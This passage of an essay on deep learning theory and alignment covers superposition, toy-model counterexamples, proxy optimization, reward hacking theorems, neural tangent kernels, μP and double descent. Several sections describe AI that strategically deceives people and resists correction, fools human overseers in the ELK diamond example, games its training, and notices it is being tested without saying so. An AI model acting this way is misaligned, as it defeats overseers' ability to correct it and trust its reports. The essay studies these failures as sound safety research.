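Other critics think that theorists should be studying the data rather than the learning process. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* called existing theories of the learning process fairly impressive, and argued that if they still can't explain what frontier models do, the explanation probably lies in the data. The commenter also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method does well on all conceivable data. A model that generalizes must therefore be exploiting structure that its training data share with its later tasks. Writing Ruby code clearly resembles writing Python code more than it resembles designing a jet turbine,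 but no theory can yet derive this from the three tasks' loss functions.

LawrenceC answered that a theory's sophistication isn't evidence that it is good, since the theory of 2016 was sophisticated too. The random-label experiment had already shown that an explanation of generalization must refer to what the network is learning. If theories of learning have been useless in practice, there is little reason to expect a theory of data to do better. The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to the learner. It needs suitable biases of its own, and LawrenceC gives the example of a rock, which learns nothing from any amount of data.

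The results support both sides. The network that generalized and the one that memorized differed only in their training labels, so the data matter. But Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain network, with three hidden layers and about as many parameters as Inception, on the true labels. It too fit the training images perfectly, but it scored only 52.4 percent on the test images, 33 points below Inception. The data were the same, so the difference must come from the network and how it was trained.

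A theory of data is also hard to find. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a favorable review from May 2026, treats the question as a serious one but reports no satisfying answer. It names single-index models as the closest attempt. In these models, the correct output depends on the input x only through its position along one direction w, as in y = g(w·x). They express the idea that only a few directions in the data matter, but they fall far short of describing language.

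### Informal toy models

In the same exchange, LawrenceC claimed that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works if the features seldom occur together, because they then seldom interfere. Researchers demonstrated it in tiny networks, with little formal mathematics. The idea led to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. According to LawrenceC, at least one frontier company uses variants of them in production.

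By late 2026 the comparison looks less favorable. Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" in June. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published negative results for them on practical tasks, and in December 2025 its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of that team described a project on models that can tell when they are being tested. He said that subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another had worked, while the ambitious methods had not.

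Anthropic has been moving in a similar direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks toward work that could help safety within about 18 months.

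The toy model is now in dispute. Its main support in real networks came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for these neurons, and blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying it. He calls this a working hypothesis. He reports that when he improved the architecture and kept the model size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers got a useful tool from a toy model that misdescribed the networks they built it to explain.

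## The narrower use of theorems to refute safety arguments

A theorem about a simple model can refute a safety argument without predicting what large networks do. If someone argues that a training method is always safe, one solved example in which it fails is enough to refute the argument, however little the example resembles a language model. Supporters and critics of learning mechanics mostly argue over whether such theorems can also explain or predict what large networks do.

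Suppose a developer claims that a method produces a well-behaved system whatever the task, data or architecture. A proof that the method fails in one toy model refutes this claim, however much the toy differs from a frontier system, because the claim covers toy models too. The developer can still defend the method, but only by naming a condition that the toy model violates and showing that the real system meets it. Nagarajan and Kolter used a theorem this way when they showed, with one linear classifier, that uniform convergence cannot always explain generalization.

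Forecasting that a frontier system will fail in the same way requires evidence that it shares whatever caused the toy model's failure, which the proof can't establish. Many more toy models with the same failure might make a theorist more suspicious, but they wouldn't prove anything about a system outside the collection. A toy model in which the method works also doesn't prove that the method is safe elsewhere.

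### Worst cases as a research method

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), built a research program on this asymmetry. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between proposing a training algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to rule the algorithm out. Christiano argues this is faster than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice. He can also use simple or extreme toy cases, since the algorithm is supposed to work in those too.

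In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) present the method as a game between a builder and a breaker. In their example, an AI guards a diamond and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. It might find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, so the video still looks fine. The builder adds a "reporter" that answers questions about what is really happening, and trains it on cases simple enough for people to know the answers.

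The breaker responds with a toy model in which both the AI and the humans reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. Two reporters would do equally well in training. One translates what the AI knows into human terms, and the other works out what a human would believe after watching the video. They differ only when a plan fools humans, which is when people need the reporter. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks will reason in messier ways. But they require that the training strategy not fail if a network did happen to reason like this, "regardless of how likely that is".

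They insist on the worst case because a strategy that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. Christiano also doubts that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning, because he has seen no alignment proposal that needs complexity to work.

In a comment on Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah welcomed the use of counterexamples. Another commenter worried about solutions that work on toy models and then fail in practice. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety. At best, he hopes for convincing arguments, years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story, and then a great deal of experimental work. When the commenter Wei Dai raised the poor record of security proofs in cryptography, Christiano replied that for almost any practical system with such a proof, he would expect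 to find attacks that the proof doesn't rule out.

### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, challenge an assumption that they describe as common but often unstated, namely that "better optimization will produce more value" for the people an AI works for. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes s₁, s₂, and so on, all of which a human values. They assume that:

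- the human's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute;
- resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- a robot optimizes a proxy that rises with some attributes but omits at least one, and it continues until the proxy is as high as possible.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

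This need not harm the human, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it must. For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Without the condition, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

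A case with three attributes meets the condition. Suppose a video service cares about ad revenue (s₁), engagement quality (s₂) and community well-being (s₃), with

U = (1 − e^(−s₁)) + (1 − e^(−s₂)) + (1 − e^(−s₃)) and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ 3.

Each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The proxy consists of the first two terms of U and leaves out well-being. The robot starts where well-being is high and moves resources evenly into the other two attributes:

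| Revenue | Engagement | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.79 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.90 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 1.90 | −17.19 |

Utility improves at first and then collapses, while the proxy rises throughout. How bad the outcome gets depends on the floor. If well-being cannot fall below zero, the robot stops at the third row, where the service is only slightly worse off than at the start. The harm also depends on diminishing returns. If U were s₁ + s₂ + s₃, moving resources between attributes would leave utility at 3, and the incomplete proxy would do no harm.

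Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same model to examine remedies. If the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. Alternatively, the human can keep replacing the proxy with one covering the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing. If the robot may waste resources, the human's choice with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

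### Reward functions that cannot be hacked

A developer might hope to find a simpler proxy that never conflicts with the true goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are its expected total rewards under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

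J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then improves one score and worsens the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same score. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. The set of all policies meets the condition, as do the set of policies that score close to the maximum and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so restricting attention to good or predictable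 behavior doesn't avoid the result.

This follows because expected reward is linear. A policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and the reward function supplies the weights. Each non-trivial reward function therefore increases fastest in one direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two functions share that direction, some step raises one and lowers the other, and in an open set that step can always be made small enough to stay inside the set.

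Skalse and colleagues illustrate the role of the policy set with a cleaning robot. The true reward gives one point each for a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the pair is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen loses at most one point of true reward and any gain on the proxy adds at least one. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both measures. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward, so the policy with the higher proxy score has the lower true reward.

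For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there are always non-trivial unhackable pairs that are not equivalent, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. So a developer can't argue that a proxy is safe merely because it is a simpler version of the true goal. The developer also has to specify which policies the system could adopt.

### Whether anyone relied on the claim

A refutation matters only if someone relied on the claim it refutes, and few developers would say that optimizing an incomplete proxy is always safe. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a consensus that developers should limit how far training moves a model from its original behavior. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover training with such a limit, because in their theorem the robot never stops early. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues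 still applies if the original model gives every action some probability, because the policies within the limit then contain an open set. In that case the limit can't make the proxy unhackable, though it can reduce the damage from hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the theorem's result by comparing only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. The proxy is unhackable for this pair if the optimized policy is no worse than the reference under the true reward. This requirement is much weaker, and arguably closer to what a developer needs to know.

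The best reply is that people often rely on universal claims without stating them. For example, a developer who expects today's methods to work on much more capable successors is assuming something that no present test can confirm. Faced with a counterexample, the developer has to say what will keep those systems safe, such as a limit on the possible harm or a restricted set of policies. Others can then check whether the real system has that protection.

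### Possible in principle, rare in practice

A failure that a theorem proves possible may still be too rare to matter. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts harmless conflicts. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would give no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to discover a solution while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies for nine settings. Optimizing these proxies led to reward hacking in five of the settings, but we couldn't have picked out those five using a theorem that classifies nearly every proxy as hackable.

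One good answer is that optimization searches for high-scoring policies. Policies that exploit a flaw in the proxy may be a tiny fraction of all policies, but a strong enough optimizer will tend to find them if they have the highest proxy scores. This answer works only for failures that raise the proxy score. In the diamond example, both reporters score equally well in training, so training favors the one that imitates human beliefs only if the human labels contain mistakes, which that reporter would copy. How often training would produce that reporter is an empirical question that the counterexample leaves open.

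People who study worst cases don't have to believe that the worst case is likely. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano guesses there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Many of those methods try to influence how a model generalizes from its training, and he points out that they could all fail together if very capable models learn to game their training regardless of its details. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now also wants to estimate how often a model will cause catastrophe, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes training the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

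Worst-case research can also reject a method because of one plausible failure story, even though the method might work on every system anyone builds. Christiano therefore wants experiments to proceed in parallel, and he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. He also checks whether his stories are coherent. One involved an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in atomic detail, which is impossible if the simulation has to include the computer running it. A more realistic version of the story still raised the original difficulty. But "plausible" has no exact definition, and anyone who dismisses a counterexample as implausible is making a forecast about real systems.

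### From refutation to forecast

The five grades rate forecasts, so either theorem needs a grade when someone uses it to predict what will happen, but not when it serves only to refute a universal claim. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", yet they also write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim about hackability but not the conclusion about safe optimization.

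Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that trained models always deviate somewhat from what their developers intended and that strong optimization can turn such deviations into severe failures. They consider severe failure the plausible default, because milder outcomes require narrow conditions, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. Theorems can show that both severe and milder outcomes are possible. But to call either one the default, Maier and colleagues would need evidence about the errors that real training produces, such as whether they are heavy-tailed, with extreme values unusually common.

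## Whether large networks behave like their linear approximations

Theorems about kernel regression, random-feature models and linearized networks assume that a network's internal features don't change during training. Much of the disagreement over toy models starts with whether this is true of large networks. The theorems may describe a large network well if training barely changes its features, but they leave out much of what the network learns if training reshapes them.

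Frontier models are very wide, but their width alone doesn't show that they are nearly linear in their weights. As a network widens, it can approach either of two limits, depending on how its designers scale its output. The neural tangent kernel exactly describes networks in only one of these limits, where they are linear in their weights.

### Two limits of one network

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, work through the difference in a network with one hidden layer of n units. In slightly simplified form, the network is

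f(x) = n^(−a) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx),

where x is a single number, φ is a smooth nonlinear function, and the weights uᵢ and vᵢ start at random values of ordinary size. The features are the hidden values φ(uᵢx).

The neural tangent kernel corresponds to a = 1/2, which divides the output by √n. The gradient for each uᵢ then contains a factor of 1/√n, so one training step moves each hidden unit by only about 1/√n. The output still moves by about 1, because each of the n units contributes about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, all with the same sign. At a width of 10,000, for example, each unit moves by about 0.01 while the output moves by about 1. As n goes to infinity, the features stop moving and the network becomes identical to its linearization. A higher learning rate would not prevent this, because moving each unit by 1 would move the output by about √n and make training diverge.

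Setting a = 1 divides the output by n instead. Training now stays stable at a learning rate n times larger, so each hidden unit moves by about 1 however wide the network is. Theorists call this the mean-field limit.

| | Output divided by √n | Output divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Constant | Proportional to n |
| Movement of each hidden unit per step | About 1/√n | About 1 |
| Movement of the output per step | About 1 | About 1 |
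| Infinitely wide network | Fixed features (lazy) | Changing features (rich) |

Yang and Hu extended the analysis to deeper networks whose initial weights and learning rates scale as powers of the width. They proved that if training is stable and changes the output, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes particular smooth nonlinearities and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with width. Networks initialized in the usual way follow a fixed kernel in this limit, once the learning rate is low enough to keep very wide networks stable.

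Pre-training helps in the feature-learning limit but not in the fixed-kernel limit. Developers often reuse a pre-trained network by replacing its last layer and training only the new one. In the fixed-kernel limit, pre-training doesn't change how similar the network's features are for any two inputs, so the new layer does no better than it would on a random network. Yang and Hu show that pre-training doesn't help in this limit even if fine-tuning updates every layer. They call this "a fatal weakness of the NTK theory" as a model of practical networks. They also computed both limits for Word2Vec, an early method for learning numerical representations of words. The fixed-kernel limit gave essentially random representations of US cities and states, while the feature-learning limit separated the cities from the states.

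The Alignment Forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* brought this argument to alignment researchers. One commenter suspected that people were misinterpreting the proofs, since tiny changes in many neurons might add up to a useful change in some combination of them. The post's author conceded that a few combinations do change, but replied that this allows only the weakest kind of transfer. For example, transfer between two tasks that involve eyes would require both to relate eyes to the output in exactly the same way. The author also cited an experiment in which the kernel solution was less accurate than the trained network by 0.5 percent on MNIST, 13 percent on CIFAR and 18 percent on part of ImageNet. The commenter, who had asked for experiments, moved partway toward the author's view.

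### Networks against their linearizations

That experiment suggests that the linear approximation gets worse as tasks get harder, but the pattern is less regular than that. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, 2021) trained three kinds of network and their linearizations on the same images with different labels.

With natural labels, the networks often outperformed their linearizations. The task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR10 from the other five. Some networks did much better, but mostly when the training set was large. With few examples, a network can fit the data without moving far from its initial weights, so the linear approximation stays accurate. Frontier models are pre-trained on trillions of tokens, which is very far from this small-data case.

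The linearizations were more accurate than the networks when the labels were derived from the kernel itself. The neural tangent kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of outputs ordered from easiest to hardest for kernel regression to learn. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues labeled each image by the sign of one eigenfunction. On the 400th, ResNet18, a convolutional network, scored 64.7 percent on new images, and its linearization scored 92.8 percent. When they linearized the network around its trained weights instead of its initial ones, the linearization's score fell to 57.8 percent. Training had changed the kernel to fit the labels, which made learning faster but led to overfitting. With the images' natural labels, the same kind of change improved the accuracy of some networks.

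The results with these artificial labels show that the advantage of real networks depends on the task. They don't suggest that linearized networks would do well on ordinary tasks, because the labels favored the kernel. The tasks that were harder for the networks were also harder for their linearizations, even where the scores differed widely. A kernel theorem may therefore be a fair guide to which of two tasks will be harder for a network, but a poor guide to its accuracy.

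Kernel theory also tends to overestimate how much data a network needs. Simon and colleagues point to proofs that networks which learn features can need fewer examples than kernel methods. In a single-index model, for example, the output might be a cubic function of one direction in 100-dimensional data. A kernel that treats all directions alike has to account for all 171,700 cubic combinations of the inputs. A network that learns features can first find the direction, which is described by only 100 numbers, and then fit a curve along it.

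### Early training and fine-tuning

The linear approximation does better at the beginning of training. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer network at first makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model of its inputs. This is a stronger claim than linearity in the weights, since a linearized network can still be a complicated function of its inputs. The network's width only has to exceed the number of input dimensions, d, by a factor that grows as a small power of d, and it can be much smaller than the number of training examples. The theorem also assumes that the inputs have roughly independent components once their correlations are removed.

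In one experiment with 50 input dimensions and 20,000 training examples, the network and the linear model were indistinguishable for the first 1,000 steps, after which the linear model stopped improving and the network kept improving. Hu and colleagues also found early linear learning in convolutional networks and on real data. Their proof allows the network to leave the fixed-kernel regime later in training, so it is compatible with the evidence that features change. One account of grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fit its training data, relies on a similar change from lazy to rich training.

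Fine-tuning is the best case for linearity in language models. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked why a model with more than 100 million parameters doesn't overfit when fine-tuned on a couple of dozen examples. They extended the neural tangent kernel to Adam, the optimizer most language-model developers use, and worked out conditions under which the kernel could describe fine-tuning. In experiments on 14 tasks, training often behaved as the kernel predicted when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which the model had already learned to do in pre-training.

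Simon and colleagues also cite Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear. Their formula, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it, gives the effect of one training step on the model's answer to a different prompt:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −η A K G.

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the model's raw output scores. K is the neural tangent kernel between the two prompts, and A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same framework to supervised fine-tuning, to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to reinforcement learning.

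The formula is useful, but it is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks. It recomputes K at every step, and any smooth network is nearly linear over a small enough step, whereas a kernel theorem needs K to stay nearly constant over the whole run. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a more direct measurement of laziness during the fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B. It also notes that the result of Malladi and colleagues depends on the prompts and the scale of training. The paper describes a method that adds a penalty to keep the weights where the linear approximation is accurate, which would be unnecessary if fine-tuning were always lazy.

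The two bodies of evidence are consistent if pre-training is rich and some fine-tuning is lazy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest this could happen because training aligns the kernel with the task, so a linear approximation around the trained weights should work well for similar tasks. But the kernel that governs fine-tuning then contains everything the model learned in pre-training, and we can't work out what that is from theorems about random features.

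The linearized network gets the grade "missed" as a model of pre-training, because pre-training depends on features changing and the linearized network's features are fixed. It gets "explained afterwards" for prompt-based fine-tuning on small datasets, because developers already knew that such fine-tuning worked and the kernel gives a plausible reason why. The match is qualitative, and the evidence comes from research-size models.

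### Choosing hyperparameters for large models

The rich limit has led to a practical method for choosing a large model's learning rate. Tuning it by trial and error on the large model takes too much compute, and the best value for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best learning rate for networks trained on CIFAR10 under the standard scaling shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192.

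The standard scaling updates some layers too fast and others too slowly. In a wide transformer, the output scores and the attention scores blow up after a single step, while the word embeddings, which represent each token as a list of numbers, change at the same rate at any width. Lowering the overall learning rate stops the blow-up, but then the embeddings barely learn. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, instead sets a separate scale for each kind of weight, so that every layer changes its features by an amount that doesn't depend on the width n. For the Adam optimizer, the rule is:

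| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Independent of n | Independent of n | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n | Constant | Proportional to 1/n |
| Output | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n² | Constant | Proportional to 1/n |

For transformers, μP also divides the dot product of query and key vectors by their dimension d instead of the usual √d, because training makes the vectors correlated. A developer who makes a model 16 times wider would divide the learning rate of its hidden and output weights by 16 and keep the other tuned settings the same.

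The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then copied its settings to the large one. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as pre-training the large model. With the copied settings, the large model had a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. Its scores on a set of standard tests were comparable to those of the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

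Some of the improvement may have come from two other differences between the runs. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the new model trained at higher numerical precision, which the researchers adopted after training had repeatedly diverged. An earlier test on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, was better controlled. Settings copied from a 13-million-parameter model under μP beat the published baseline, with a test loss of 1.683 against 1.731. When the researchers copied settings under the standard scaling, training diverged.

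The proof doesn't fully explain this success. It implies that the best learning rate settles as width goes to infinity, but not that it settles by a width of 256. Transfer is useful only because the best settings converge much faster than the trained network does. If the network converged as quickly, the small model would already be as good as the large one. *Tensor Programs V* calls this difference in speed a theoretical puzzle. Simon and colleagues add that the theory doesn't account for practical networks having widths far smaller than the size of their datasets. They cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as it widens, and that these approximately determine the best settings.

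*Tensor Programs V* gave a theoretical argument only for transferring settings across width. In its experiments, settings also usually transferred across depth, batch size and training time, though the best scale for the initial weights did not transfer well across depth. The method doesn't cover regularization settings such as dropout, because the right amount of regularization depends on dataset size as well as model size.

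Theorists were still extending μP to deeper networks in 2025. In 2026 Simon and colleagues described its use for "production-size models", but there is little public record of which frontier companies used it in either year.

The grade is "predicted" because Yang and Hu derived the feature-learning limit in 2020, before the tests on large language models in 2022. The agreement is partly numerical, because the theory fixes the powers of n in the table. It is also evidence against the lazy limit, since *Tensor Programs V* argues that μP is the only scaling under which settings transfer across width. But the theory predicts how far the features should move at each step, not which features the model will learn, so an alignment researcher can conclude little from it about a model's behavior.

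### Distorted features

Two further theorems concern fine-tuning in deep linear networks, where features can change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares how well two ways of adapting a pre-trained model work on data unlike the fine-tuning examples. Linear probing freezes the features and trains only a new last layer, or head, while full fine-tuning trains the whole model.

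In the model f(x) = v·Bx, the matrix B computes the features and v is the head. The gradient for B is zero in every direction orthogonal to all the training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like the training examples but not those of other inputs. The head adjusts to the changed features, so it is wrong for the unchanged ones.

A case with two inputs and one feature shows the size of the effect. Suppose pre-training found the feature 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, and the correct output is exactly twice this feature, or 1.6x₁ + 1.2x₂. In all the fine-tuning examples x₂ = 0, and the head starts at zero. The results are:

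| Method | Head | Learned feature | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 1.6x₁ + 1.2x₂ |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.15 | 1.40x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 1.6x₁ + 0.69x₂ |

Linear probing and full fine-tuning both fit the training examples perfectly. Full fine-tuning adjusts both the head and the first coefficient of the feature, so the head reaches only 1.15 and the response to x₂ is 43 percent too small. Linearizing the network around its starting weights removes this error. Because the head starts at zero, changes to the feature have no first-order effect on the output, so training the linearized network is the same as linear probing. A theorem about linearized networks would have wrongly implied that full fine-tuning is safe here.

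The general theorem assumes that the pre-trained features are good and that the new data include directions outside the training examples. Under these conditions, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on the new data at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't help. The analysis suggests training the head first and then fine-tuning everything as a remedy. In the example above, the head would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so nothing would need to change.

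Kumar and colleagues tested this with large pre-trained image models on ten datasets with a shift between training and test data. Full fine-tuning averaged 85 percent accuracy on familiar data and 59 percent on shifted data, against 83 and 66 percent for linear probing. Training the head first beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data. Full fine-tuning also changed the features more for familiar images than for shifted ones, and training the head first reduced the change by a factor of 10 to 100. The theorem's conditions mattered too, since full fine-tuning could score higher when the pre-trained features were worse or the shift was small.

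The result meets the grade "predicted" for pre-trained image models, with a qualitative match. The loss of accuracy alone would count only as "explained afterwards", but the theory also implied the pattern of feature changes and that training the head first would help. Practitioners had sometimes done this already, though not to make models robust to unfamiliar data.

The theorem is untested for frontier language models, and it probably applies less to ordinary instruction tuning, which keeps the pre-trained output layer. Keeping that layer may also explain why Malladi and colleagues saw kernel-like training when the task was to fill in a missing word. The theorem is more relevant when developers attach a new head to a language model, for example to score answers or flag dangerous requests. Such a classifier could do well on its test set and still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

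### Overtrained language models

The overtraining theorem of Springer and colleagues also uses a two-layer linear network. The network learns more directions as pre-training continues, and fine-tuning can damage each of them. To test whether small language models also grow more fragile with training, the researchers added noise to them. Noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer a model had trained, and with larger noise the error started rising earlier in training.

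Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern on mathematics, code and question answering. At high enough learning rates, longer pre-training made the models worse even at the task they were fine-tuned on. Smaller updates reduced the damage but could limit what the model learned. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, the harm also depended on the task. After fine-tuning to handle images, the model did worse on some standard text tests but not on the image task.

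One possible reason the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no harm is that they were trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Their ratio was only about 430, while the 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse at about 2,500. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, reached nearly 1,900. If this ratio governs the effect, developers could be approaching the turning point with models of that size, but the theorem doesn't imply that it does, and nobody has shown it.

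The noise experiments support the mechanism better than the OLMo results alone do, because they test how fragile the weights are without depending on a particular fine-tuning dataset. The grade is still "explained afterwards" for research-size models and "untested" for frontier systems.

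## Double descent in linear regression and in language models

Double descent is a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model gains parameters. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. The traditional statistical account covers only the first fall and the rise. In this account, a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large also fits chance patterns, so the best size is somewhere between. This doesn't explain large neural networks, which can fit even random labels yet do well on new data when trained on true ones.

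Linear regression has the same peak, and there theorists can calculate its height.

### The risk formula

Hastie and colleagues consider regression with p parameters and n examples, where both numbers grow while their ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. In the simplest version the features are isotropic (uncorrelated, with equal variance), the noise has variance σ², and the squared coefficients of the true linear rule add up to r². There is no ridge penalty, so the method takes the smallest solution if many fit the examples. The risk is the expected squared difference between the model's prediction and the true rule on a new input, and it approaches

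σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

Below the threshold, the model's coefficients are right on average, so all the error comes from noise. This error equals σ²/n times the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of the inputs' sample covariance. Each eigenvalue measures how much the training inputs vary along one direction. Random matrix theory gives 1/(1 − γ) as the average of 1/λ, and there are p eigenvalues, so the error is σ²γ/(1 − γ). Above the threshold, only n eigenvalues are nonzero, and the same calculation gives a noise error of σ²/(γ − 1). There is also a second error, because n examples cover only n of the p directions. On average, the model captures a share n/p of the true signal and misses the rest, which adds r²(1 − 1/γ) to the error.

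With σ² = r² = 1, the formula gives the risks below. The last column shows the risk with the best ridge penalty, which here is λ = γ.

| γ | Missed signal | Noise | Risk without a penalty | Risk with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The peak occurs because some eigenvalues are close to zero when γ is close to 1, and dividing by them magnifies the noise. Suppose, for example, that the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and the two training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The correct outputs are 2 and 2.1, but noise raises the second to 2.2. The only coefficients that fit both outputs are then (0, 2) instead of (1, 1). The inputs barely differ, so a small error in one output causes a large change in the coefficients. On the new input (1, −1),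 where the right answer is 0, the model predicts −2.

If we add a third feature that is unrelated to the output and happens to be 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, many solutions fit, and the smallest is about (1.00, 1.00, 0.10). The model still reproduces the noisy output exactly, but the extra coefficient absorbs the noise and leaves the other two nearly correct.

The same formula implies that adding data can increase the risk, the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With 100 parameters, going from 50 examples to 90 raises the risk from 1.5 to 9.1, because the number of examples gets closer to the threshold of 100. At 200 examples, the risk falls to 1.

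### Why the simplest version does not reward size

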